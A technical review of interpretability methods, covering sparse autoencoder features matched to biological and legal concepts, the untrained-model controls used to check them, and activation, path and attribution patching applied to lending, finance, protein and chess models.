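A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. Under this rule, up to 2,548 SAE features per layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's original neurons.

The adjusted score is sensible but lenient. A feature that finds every domain passes with a precision just over one third, so almost two thirds of its active positions can lie outside the concept. Three features matched the beta barrels of TonB-dependent receptors, barrel-shaped proteins in the outer membrane of some bacteria. One scored 0.998 and was specific to them. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 because they also responded to other kinds of beta barrel. All three count towards the 2,548, although "beta barrel" would describe those two better than the Swiss-Prot label.

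Some apparent errors were actually missing labels in Swiss-Prot. One feature responds to a single position in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active in one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in that protein. Missing labels can therefore make a feature seem less accurate than it is.

For features without a Swiss-Prot match, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, write descriptions from examples. They tested the descriptions of 1,200 features by having Claude use them to predict how strongly each feature would respond to new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. But Claude also had database information about the new proteins, so even a vague description could have scored well. Experts still do much of this work by hand,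 as *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* notes of its own features. Matching a feature to a label also doesn't show whether ESM-2 uses the feature, which Simon and Zou tested separately by steering a few features.

Another approach is to use the labels during training. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reserved some of an SAE's features for known protein concepts and trained them to switch on when a concept was present. This gives each of those features a clear meaning from the start, which may help with steering. But agreement with the labels is then weaker evidence about the protein model, because the labels shaped the features.

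### Untrained models and partly random SAEs

An SAE with thousands of features might match some labels regardless of what the model has learned. To test this, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the same values. They then trained new SAEs on the shuffled model's activations and repeated the comparison. No feature matched any of the biological concepts, but hundreds matched individual amino acids. They tried six training settings per layer for the shuffled model and 20 for the real one, but this slight disadvantage can hardly explain a fall from thousands of concept matches to none.

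The amino-acid detectors still appear in a scrambled network because even that network gives each amino acid its own starting vector. An SAE can find directions that separate the amino acids even though the network has learned no biology. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same pattern in the Pythia family of general language models. They had one language model describe each SAE feature and then use the description to identify the tokens that activate it. In the larger models, features from randomised networks often scored about as well as those from trained ones. But the randomised networks' features were simpler, and most responded to only one or a few tokens, while the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

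These results cast doubt on some matches in DNA models. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, trained an SAE on HyenaDNA, a small model of the human genome. One feature peaks wherever the DNA letter is C, but an SAE on an untrained network would probably have such a feature too. Other features matched sites where particular proteins attach to DNA. These matches are more interesting, but Guan and colleagues report no untrained control, so it is hard to tell how much they depend on what HyenaDNA learned. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) included an untrained copy of its biomedical image model as a control and compared feature scores with the average over 100 random groups of samples.

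Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values and trained the encoder as usual. In another, they left the encoder's weights random and trained only its thresholds and the decoder. On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs scored 0.87 for how well descriptions predicted their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, for how well individual features picked out labelled concepts.

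With 73,728 features to choose from, a researcher can apparently find a good match for many labels even if training has barely shaped the dictionary. Such a match shows, as a probe would, that the model's activations contain the information, but not that the SAE has found a unit the model uses. Simon and Zou's comparisons with neurons and with a shuffled model do not address this possibility. Training a partly random SAE on the real ESM-2 would show how many of the 2,548 matches depend on a learned dictionary.

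### Legal factors and the words that express them

CATO, a system for teaching legal argument, catalogues 26 factors that matter in American trade-secret cases, each of which favours one side. Factor F19, for example, is that the plaintiff took no security measures, which helps the defendant. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for all 26 in three general models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B), using public SAEs also trained on general text.

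Real cases usually involve several factors at once, so Zhang and Ashley built a corpus of short artificial passages. One language model wrote passages of two to four sentences, a second labelled them against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. This gave 6,992 passages that express a factor and 901 that express none. A human check of 220 passages, blind to the models' labels, agreed with them in 217 cases. Zhang and Ashley used about half the corpus for training and half for testing.

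They averaged each SAE feature's strength over the tokens in each passage. For each factor, they ranked the features by how well each one alone separated training passages with that factor from the rest. They then trained a simple classifier on the best feature and another on the best five. As a baseline, they used five features picked at random, repeated 20 times. The table gives the average AUC over the 26 factors at the middle of the three layers tested. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

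| Model | Five random features | Best single feature | Best five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.551 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.954 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.578 | 0.950 | 0.986 |

Probes on the full activations scored higher still, with at least 0.998 for every factor at the best layer. Some factors needed more than one feature. For F14 (the defendant used restricted materials), a single feature scored between 0.861 and 0.911 depending on the model, and five features together scored between 0.965 and 0.970.

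The comparison with random features shows that the choice of features matters, but random features are a weak baseline. Only 100 of the 32,768 or 65,536 features in the Qwen SAEs are active at any token, so most randomly chosen features will be inactive throughout a passage about trade secrets. Features that are often active in business or legal text would make a fairer comparison.

The selection was fairly stable. Zhang and Ashley redrew the training passages for Qwen3-8B three times and chose five features each time. For 22 of the 26 factors, the overlap between the sets met the threshold they had fixed in advance: shared features had to make up at least 60% of all the features in the two sets combined. For the other four factors, ten further draws produced only eight or nine different features in total, and the classifiers still worked well. This shows that the selection does not depend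 on particular passages. However, the SAE stayed the same throughout, and a newly trained one might divide the activations differently.

The main difficulty is that a much simpler method works just as well. Zhang and Ashley also trained a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only how often words and pairs of neighbouring words occur in a passage, with more weight given to the rarer ones. It has no access to a language model's activations, yet its AUC on the test passages was also nearly perfect. The passages evidently contain enough distinctive wording to identify their factors. Three of the four examples that the study prints for F19 contain the phrase "shared drive with no access controls". A feature that responded to that phrase would appear to detect F19, even if the model did not represent what a plaintiff must do to protect a trade secret.

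The probes could rely on the same clues. Each token's starting vector stays in the residual stream, so averaging the stream over a passage gives, among other things, a compressed count of its words. A linear classifier might be able to recover the factor from that count alone, without using anything the layers compute about the facts.

A feature can also have a high AUC but fail on the distinctions that matter most in law. F16 applies when someone could discover the information by reverse engineering, and F25 applies when the defendant actually did so. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature scored best for both factors. Passages about F16 make up only 3–4% of the negative examples for F25, so a classifier that could not tell the two factors apart at all, but was otherwise perfect, would still have an AUC of about 0.98 for F25.

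Zhang and Ashley acknowledge the problem and propose passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording, such as a case where someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. A word-count classifier should do badly on these, so an SAE feature that still did well would be much better evidence of a legal concept. They also plan to test the classifiers on real judicial opinions, because the same procedure generated both their training and test passages.

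### Evo 2's prophage feature on new genomes

A feature may match an expert label convincingly on the data where researchers found the match, but less well on other data. One example comes from Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes how they trained the model from scratch on up to 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The model combines attention with convolutions, another way of mixing information between positions, so it is not a pure transformer.

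The interpretability company Goodfire trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 26 of the smaller, 32-layer version of Evo 2 (*Interpreting Evo 2*, 2025). Half of the training data came from bacteria and archaea, and half from organisms such as plants and animals. The team chose layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting on a first inspection, though it may not be the best layer for every purpose. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found SAE features easier to interpret than Evo 2's raw activations on 42 of 55 tests with human DNA, particularly in intermediate layers.

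One feature, f/19746, switched on in prophages, which are the DNA of viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. Neither Evo 2 nor the SAE was trained with labels showing where prophages were. Brixi and colleagues suggested that such features could help find new prophages. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* displays features that match known genomic concepts across 100 bacterial genomes.

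Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. It switched on cleanly in the prophages of some genomes, but in others it was noisy throughout or active mainly outside them. Its average Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.636 after processing that smoothed the signal and merged neighbouring hits. A small neural network trained to recognise viral DNA from Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool that combines searches for known viral genes with a neural network, scored 0.794.

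A score of 0.636 is impressive for a single feature that emerged without labels, given that the comparison network had thousands of labelled examples to learn from. The score is probably a little too low, because the list of known prophages is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues examined 305 unlisted regions that at least two models had flagged, and judged 22 to be likely viruses. But a biologist using f/19746 would not know in advance whether an unfamiliar bacterium belonged to the clean group or the noisy one.

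*LAMBDA* also shows how well an untrained network can do on an easier task, telling short pieces of viral DNA from bacterial DNA. A linear probe on Evo 2's activations reached an MCC of 0.951 with pieces of 2,000 letters. The same probe on a randomly initialised Evo 2 reached 0.618, so a score of 0.6 on this task would not be evidence of anything learned in training. Lindsey and colleagues also shuffled the letters within each piece, which keeps the proportions of the four letters but destroys their order. The MCC of the classifier based on Evo 2 fell to 0.012, so letter proportions explain almost none of its success. Shuffling also destroys short strings of letters, so a classifier that counts those strings would be a closer equivalent of the TF-IDF test.

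Lindsey and colleagues offer two explanations for the feature's uneven performance. Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some kinds of bacteria, or it may spread its information about prophages over many features, of which f/19746 is only one. Comparing the feature with the classifier genome by genome would help decide between them. If Evo 2 has not learned enough about certain bacteria, the classifier should perform poorly on the same genomes as the feature. If the information is spread out, the classifier should still do well on those genomes, and adding a few more features should improve the result, as it did for legal factor F14.

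## How activation patching locates layers and attention heads

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information found inside it, by replacing one internal value at a time and measuring how the answer changes. A logit lens reading, or a match between a feature and an expert label, does not show this. Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), researchers at the American lender Discover, applied the method to fair-lending law in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. Fair-lending law forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race and similar traits. The researchers studied GPT-2 Small, a general model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads and no special training in finance.

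One of their prompts describes two applicants with the same income. James has a credit score of 600 and qualified for a loan of $80,000, while Mary has a score of 800 and qualified for only $40,000. The prompt asks, "Is this a gender-based fair lending violation?", and the expected answer is "Yes". A second version replaces Mary with a man called Joe, which changes the expected answer to "No". Researchers call the first version the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt.

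### One replacement at a time

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, here "Yes" minus "No".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one chosen place with the stored clean one. Later layers then compute as usual from the altered value.
4. Record the new logit difference.
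5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every place of interest and plot the effects as a map.

A place can be the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one MLP, or the output of one head. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the effects on a common scale:

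score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it completely restored the clean result. Scores can also be below 0 or above 1.

The lending prompts have 61 tokens, so mapping the residual stream at the start of each of the 12 layers takes 732 patched runs per pair. The results at either end are predictable, because patching Joe's position before the first layer turns that word into "Mary", and patching the final position after the last layer restores the whole clean answer. The layers in between are more useful because they show the effect moving from one position to another. Golgoon and colleagues found that information from the first mention of Mary began to reach the final position around layers 5 and 6. Patching also had an effect at the word "gender" in the question. Both prompts contain that word, so earlier layers must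 have carried something about the applicants to that position.

### Restoring and inserting

The procedure above restores clean activations in a corrupted run, which tests whether they are sufficient to recover the answer. Researchers can also insert corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean activations were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* why the two directions can pick out different components.

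Suppose head A detects that the applicants differ in sex, head B detects that the applicant with the better score got the smaller loan, and a later MLP makes "Yes" more likely only if both are true. If the corrupted prompt changes both facts, restoring A or B alone doesn't restore the answer, because the other is still missing. Restoring the MLP's output does. Inserting a corrupted value into any of the three in the clean run breaks the answer, so patching in this direction finds them all.

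The pattern reverses if either head alone can trigger the MLP. Restoring A or B is then enough to trigger it, but inserting a corrupted value into just one of them has no effect, because the other still triggers the MLP.

Restoring a late component also restores whatever earlier layers computed for it on the clean prompt. In the first version of the example, the MLP's output is sufficient only because A and B had already contributed to it in the clean run. Golgoon and colleagues patched only from clean to corrupted, so their maps are evidence about which components are sufficient, but not about which are necessary.

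### The corruption, the metric and the size of the patch

Patching can find only components whose values differ between the two prompts. The two lending prompts differ in the applicant's sex but have the same credit scores and loan amounts. Head B in the example above would have the same value in both runs, so patching would not reveal it, even though the legal conclusion depends on it.

Much of the evidence on how such choices matter comes from a simpler task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 Small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Three heads in late layers, which they call name movers, copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda corrupted this task in two ways. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", which changes the name that is repeated, patching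 individual heads found only one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the opening clause, which are the names that the heads copy from, almost every version of the method found all three.

The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", using the larger GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, but swapping in another landmark produced hardly any peak. Across the settings they tried, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

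Noise may create activations that never occur with ordinary text. On the name task, the name movers normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise on the second "John", they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with similar ones where possible. For a medical model, that would mean replacing one drug name with another of the same token length instead of adding noise to its vector.

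The choice of metric can hide a component. Head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11, counting both from zero) works against the right answer on the name task. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring this head could lower it by at most 0.03, too little to stand out from the other heads. The effect was visible in the logit difference, which has no lower limit. Probability also distorts the size of effects. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

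They prefer the logit difference but warn that it can give false positives. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model and evens out its predictions will also move the logit difference towards the clean value. Checking the two logits separately can help detect this.

Patching several layers together can have a larger effect than the summed effects of patching each one separately. In GPT-2 XL, replacing five neighbouring MLPs together gave a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. A result like this locates a behaviour in the group of layers, not in the middle layer specifically.

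### Following one path

Patching a head changes everything that later components receive from it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what one chosen component receives. A small network shows the difference. Let f₀ double its input and f₁ square whatever it receives:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

With the clean input x = 1, f₀ gives 2, f₁ gives 9, and the output is 12. With the corrupted input x = 0, f₀ gives 0. Replacing f₀'s output with this 0 everywhere it is used in the clean run lowers the final output to 2, a drop of 10. Replacing it only in the final sum lowers the final output by 2, and replacing it only in the input to f₁ lowers it by 8, so most of f₀'s effect comes through f₁.

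In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. The small network has four copies, because x appears four times when the formula is written out in full. A researcher can then corrupt some copies and leave the others clean.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from GPT-2 Small's answer. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found the name movers. They then patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries and found heads that turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Continuing in this way, they assembled a circuit of 26 heads, which contains 1.1% of all possible pairs of a head and a position.

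### Estimating patches with gradients

Exact patching takes a run for every component, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how fast the output metric M changes as an activation a changes slightly:

estimated effect = ∇M · (a′ − a)

Here a′ is the replacement value. A version that scores the connections between components needs two forward passes and one backward pass instead of thousands of forward passes, according to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025).

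The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant from a to a′. In the small network, the gradient with respect to f₀ is 7 at the clean input, so the estimated effect of replacing f₀'s value of 2 with 0 is 7 × (−2) = −14. The true effect is −10, because f₁'s curve flattens as its input shrinks.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a correction for this curvature, equal to half the second derivative times the square of the change. In the example, the correction is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4, which brings the estimate to exactly −10. Real networks have more complicated curves, so some error usually remains.

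Zhang and Wang compared estimated and exact effects for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error of plain attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. On GPT-2's name task, one head in the known circuit ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by estimated effect. The estimate was 4.4 times too small, so a researcher who examined only the top 20 estimates would have missed this head.

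The correction's effect varied across models and tasks. It cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6% for number comparisons in Gemma-2-2B, but only from 53% to 50% for factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B. On the name task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, but splitting the correction into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%.

A correction that is large relative to the estimate is also a sign that the estimate may be inaccurate, and this check flagged the head that ranked 27th. Zhang and Wang suggest screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only the flagged ones. An exact patch is still the safer check for any component that a conclusion depends on.

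### Scoring a whole circuit

A map ranks individual components, but it does not show whether the top ones reproduce the behaviour together. To test that, researchers keep a proposed circuit on its clean values and give every other component corrupted ones. The result is a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

This is the formula for a single patch applied to the whole circuit. Pomerants and colleagues used the scale it gives to score their protein circuits.

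Averaging can make the score too generous. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 2 on each of two prompts, and the corrupted runs give 0. A circuit that gives 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other has the right average, so its faithfulness is 1, although it is wrong both times. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by measuring the size of the error on each prompt before averaging:

proportion explained = 1 − (average error of the circuit) / (average error of the corrupted run)

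Both errors are distances from the full model's output, so the circuit in the example scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

They applied this measure to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. In a two-layer model, the simplest published account of these heads explained only 28% of their effect on the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions. Adding more paths to the account raised this to 49%. So an account can describe a real mechanism and still leave out most of what the heads do.

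A large denominator can also inflate the score. If a model is usually confident and correct, corrupting its input makes its loss very large, so even a poor circuit appears to recover nearly all of the model's performance. The score also doesn't penalise size, since the complete model always gets 1. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether their circuit was complete (it left out no component used for the task) and minimal (it included no irrelevant ones), and it failed the hardest of these tests.

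### What GPT-2 Small does with the lending prompts

Golgoon and colleagues began with direct logit attribution, which splits the final logit difference among the components that contribute to it. They used eight complaints, including one from a customer whose lender had refused a payment plan "because I'm on unemployment". They followed each complaint with a question about whether this was a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The logit for "Yes" was higher than the logit for "No" every time, by 0.81 on average, which made "Yes" about 2.3 times as probable.

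The right answer was "Yes" in all eight cases, so a model that favoured "Yes" after any question of this form would do just as well without recognising a violation. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, saw this kind of bias in the base version of Gemma-3-12B, a general Google model. When they asked it to answer A to approve a mortgage or B to deny it, it approved every applicant, whatever the credit risk. They think the likely reason is that "A" is more common in the training text. Like that base model, GPT-2 Small was trained to predict the next token, not to follow instructions.

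The attribution results would look much the same under either explanation. The MLPs in layers 2 and 4 raised "Yes" the most, but they might do so after any sentence beginning "Is this an example of". The logit difference grew gradually through the layers, and Golgoon and colleagues suggest this is because compliance is more complex than the name task.

The patching experiment is better designed, because the expected answer changes from "Yes" to "No". GPT-2 Small preferred the expected answer in all eight prompts, so a constant bias toward one answer cannot explain everything, but the margins were tiny. The last column of the table shows the score of a hypothetical patch that leaves no preference between the two answers (a logit difference of 0).

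| Applicants (clean / corrupted) | Clean | Corrupted | Gap | Score if "Yes" and "No" tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James and Mary / James and Joe | 0.010 | −0.207 | 0.217 | 0.95 |
| Dan and Mary / Dan and Joe | 0.093 | −0.101 | 0.194 | 0.52 |
| Sam and Mary / Sam and Joe | 0.164 | −0.072 | 0.236 | 0.31 |
| Tim and Mary / Tim and Joe | 0.088 | −0.080 | 0.168 | 0.48 |

If a patch moved the logit difference in the first pair from −0.207 to −0.100, its score would be 0.107 / 0.217, or 0.49, and it would appear to restore half the behaviour. But if "Yes" and "No" were the only options, the probability of "Yes" would have risen only from 44.8% to 47.5%. On the name task, GPT-2 Small's average logit difference is 3.56, and changing which name is repeated should roughly reverse it, so the gap is about 7. The same shift of 0.107 would score only 0.015 there.

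The small gaps also make Heimersheim and Nanda's false positive a serious possibility. In the first pair, a patch that merely made the two answers equally likely would score 0.95, almost as high as a perfect restoration. Golgoon and colleagues' maps average over the four pairs, which only partly reduces the problem.

### Head 10.7 and the rival explanations

Patching individual heads produced high scores for 10.2, 10.7 and 11.3 in the later layers, and strongly negative scores for 9.6 and 10.6. The three heads that had raised "Yes" most in the attribution analysis (11.4, 8.9 and 6.3) were not among the top heads here. Head 10.7 was one of the three that lowered "Yes" most in the attribution analysis, but one of those that raised it most under patching.

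Both results may be correct despite the change of sign. The attribution prompts were complaints and the patching prompts compared two applicants, so the head may behave differently on them. The methods also differ, since attribution measures the head's contribution on a single prompt, while patching measures the effect of replacing its corrupted value with its clean one. Suppose head 10.7 contributes −0.30 to the logit difference on a clean prompt and −0.35 on its corrupted partner. Its attribution is against "Yes" on both prompts, but restoring the clean value raises the logit difference by 0.05, a score of 0.23 in the first pair. Patching also includes the head's effects through later components, which direct attribution leaves out.

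These heads may well respond mainly to names. Wang and colleagues had already found five heads in layers 9 to 11 that directly raise or lower a name's score in GPT-2 Small's output: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7 and 11.10. Golgoon and colleagues patched whole heads and then their value vectors, and singled out eight heads in these layers, including four of those five (all but 10.0). Eight heads chosen at random from the 36 in these layers would include about one of the five on average. Some of the overlap might be because these heads have large effects on many tasks, but the lending prompts do replace one name with another.

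All four pairs replace Mary with Joe and differ only in the other man's name. Each pair also changes the order of the names, not just the applicant's sex. In the first pair, James comes first at the start of both prompts. The clean prompt later reverses the order, with "Mary and James have the same income", while the corrupted one keeps it, with "James and Joe". The other pairs follow the same pattern, so a head that tracks word order could also score well.

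Even a head that responds to sex may not detect discrimination. The words "Mary" and "She" might raise the logit for "Yes" in a question about gender, whoever got the larger loan. A better pair of prompts would keep James and Mary in both but swap their loans, so that in the corrupted version Mary has the higher score and gets the larger loan. Heads that respond only to a woman's name would then have similar values in both runs. Replacing Joe with Bob would be a further check, since it changes a name without changing the legal answer. That effect would have to be measured in raw logits rather than as a fraction of the gap between the two prompts, which should be close to zero.

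Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a suitable control for the bias towards "Yes". In a task about which of two animals is bigger, adding the same questions with "smaller" cancels out any general preference for one animal's name. Half of the lending prompts could likewise ask whether the lender complied with the law, so that the correct answer for the same facts would be "No". Adding complaints about lawful decisions, such as a refusal because of missed payments, would also help.

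Running attribution and patching on the same prompts would show whether head 10.7 really changes sign, and path patching would separate its direct effect from its indirect ones. Showing that the identified components are responsible for the task would also require measuring their faithfulness score and comparing it with that of an equal number of randomly chosen heads. Golgoon and colleagues presented their work as a first step, and their plans include larger models, prompts with bigger logit differences, and path patching.

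### Finance work since 2024

The next patching study in finance, *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), also used GPT-2 Small. Tatsat and Shater, who worked at Barclays, gave the model eight prompts such as "If a company's revenue grows steadily, its stock price will likely". They call their method attribution patching, but they describe ordinary activation patching, which uses no gradients. Heads 8.5, 10.5 and 10.7 pushed the model towards the expected answers, while heads 9.4 and 9.6 pushed it away from them.

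Heads 10.7 and 9.6 therefore have the same signs as in the lending experiment, on prompts that contain no personal names or legal content. This counts against reading them as fair-lending heads or as heads that respond only to names. However, the clean and corrupted sentences in the example that Tatsat and Shater print differ only in the last word, "increase" or "decrease", which is the answer the model is meant to predict. A corrupted sentence about falling revenue would better test whether the model connects revenue with share prices.

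Tripathy and Buckmann, at the Bank of England, used larger models and a cleaner design. They gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved about 27% of each group and made different decisions within only 22 pairs. Because the clean and corrupted results are almost the same, there is little difference for ordinary patching to explain.

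They used steering instead. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the activations for Black-associated and White-associated names, then added a multiple of it to the activations for individual applications. At layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all of 32 approvals for White-associated names into denials. Steering in either direction turned few denials into approvals.

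The result shows that the model's decision can depend on this direction, but a push of 40 times the natural difference is weak evidence about ordinary applications. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann made vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group. These changed far fewer decisions, but they were also much shorter, so the same multiple gave a weaker push. Control vectors of equal length, including random ones, would make a fairer comparison, since general damage to the model might also lead one that denies most applications to deny a few more. A search with public SAEs found no feature with a recognisable racial meaning.

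*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tests one model with financial training, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, and three general models on 8,373 pairs built from real mortgage records. Each pair presents the same finances once with a mostly White neighbourhood and once with a mostly minority one. The models' stated reasons for denial matched those of real lenders poorly, and often slightly worse for the minority version. The audit covers only the models' outputs, but pairs that receive different decisions would work well as clean and corrupted prompts for patching a finance-trained model.

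## What patching has found in models of proteins, chess, mathematics and code

In the finance experiments, the models barely preferred one answer to the other, so there was little for patching to explain. Researchers have learned more from models that do their task well and give answers that are easy to check. A hidden amino acid has a known identity, a chess puzzle has one winning move, mathematicians have tabulated the ranks of many elliptic curves, and anyone can run a short program to see its output.

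### Repeated segments in proteins

Proteins often contain two copies of the same segment, because errors in copying DNA can duplicate part of a gene. The copies then mutate separately and become less similar. Pomerants and colleagues hid one amino acid in one copy and tested whether ESM-3 and ESM-C could use the other copy to predict it.

The experiment used three sets of protein sequences. Each synthetic sequence had 200 random amino acids, with two identical copies of a segment 10 to 30 amino acids long. The second set came from natural proteins with identical copies, and the third from natural proteins whose copies differed at up to half their positions. In the third set, the hidden amino acid was always the same in both copies but next to a position where the copies differed. ESM-3 predicted the hidden amino acid correctly 99.8% of the time on the synthetic set, 99.0% on the second set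 and 79.0% on the third.

For patching, Pomerants and colleagues made a second version of each sequence by replacing every amino acid in the intact copy with its highest-scoring substitute in BLOSUM62, a standard table of how readily amino acids replace each other in evolution. KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG, for example, became RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA. The new segment is chemically similar to the old one, but it no longer matches the other copy exactly, and the V that the model needs has become an I. Components that respond only to general chemical properties should have similar values in both versions, so patching identifies those that depend on the exact match.

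In each of five runs, they used 500 sequences per task to find a circuit and another 500 to test it. They included only sequences where the model did well and the substitutions changed its prediction. They ranked the heads and MLPs with a form of attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the original and substituted values. The faithfulness test actually replaced the activations, so errors in the estimates could make a circuit larger than necessary but could not inflate its score.

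At the 85% threshold, the circuit for mutated copies (about 17% of ESM-3's components) also worked on identical copies, but the smaller circuits for identical copies (about 14%) did not fully recover performance on mutated copies. ESM-3 therefore seems to have a core mechanism for all repeats, plus extra components that handle mutations. ESM-C needed about 25% of its components for each task.

The 17% figure counts each head and each MLP as one component, but the circuit included a much larger share of the MLPs than of the heads. On average, it contained 46 of the 48 MLPs and 158 of the 1,152 heads. Inside those MLPs, about 3% of the neurons in each layer were enough to keep faithfulness at around 80%.

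The choice of heads was stable. Of the 180 heads that appeared in any of the five circuits, 149 appeared in at least four. Neurons varied much more, with only 3,394 of 9,461 passing the same test. Pomerants and colleagues grouped the stable heads by their behaviour:

| Type of head | Heads in ESM-3 | Heads in ESM-C | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-position | 99 | 62 | A fixed distance before or after the current position |
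| Amino-acid-biased | 43 | 28 | Particular amino acids |
| Induction | 7 | 12 | The matching position in the other copy |

They propose that these heads and the MLPs work in three stages. In the early layers, relative-position heads bring each position information about its neighbours, while neurons respond to single amino acids or to groups that often replace each other. In the earlier example, the hidden position and the V in the other copy would both carry the information that a G comes just before them. In the middle layers, the induction heads use such similarities to attend from the hidden position to its partner and copy the amino acid there, while many neurons that respond to repeated segments make the right answer less likely. In the last layers, MLPs adjust the final probabilities, and the amino-acid-biased heads contribute slightly.

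This account rests partly on attention patterns and on estimated effects between groups of components, and Pomerants and colleagues call it plausible, not proven. Some of the best support for it is that the proposed mechanism weakens under the conditions in which the model starts to fail. When copies were at most 10 amino acids long and differed at 25–50% of positions, ESM-3 was right only 45% of the time, compared with 96% for copies of 26 or more. The estimated contribution of the induction heads fell sharply once 30–40% of a copy of 10 amino acids had changed, but for a copy of 30 this happened only once 75–80% had changed.

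The labels on the neurons are less certain. Many of the important neurons matched groups of amino acids taken from BLOSUM62, the table used to generate the altered sequences, so the method might have been biased towards such neurons. Pomerants and colleagues checked this by shuffling the intact copy instead of substituting its letters. They recovered 83% of the neurons overall and 73.5% of those labelled for biochemical similarity, so most of the labels do not depend on the choice of alteration.

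### Future moves in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela Chess Zero's move-choosing network uses information about later moves when it picks the next one. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. In one of their puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4.

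The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a much smaller chess network does not. To make the corrupted boards, they tried a few hundred minor changes to each position, such as adding a pawn, and looked for one that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the small network. This makes patching less likely to pick out simple cues that both networks can use. They then inserted activations from the corrupted board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time, to test whether the original activations are necessary for finding the winning move.

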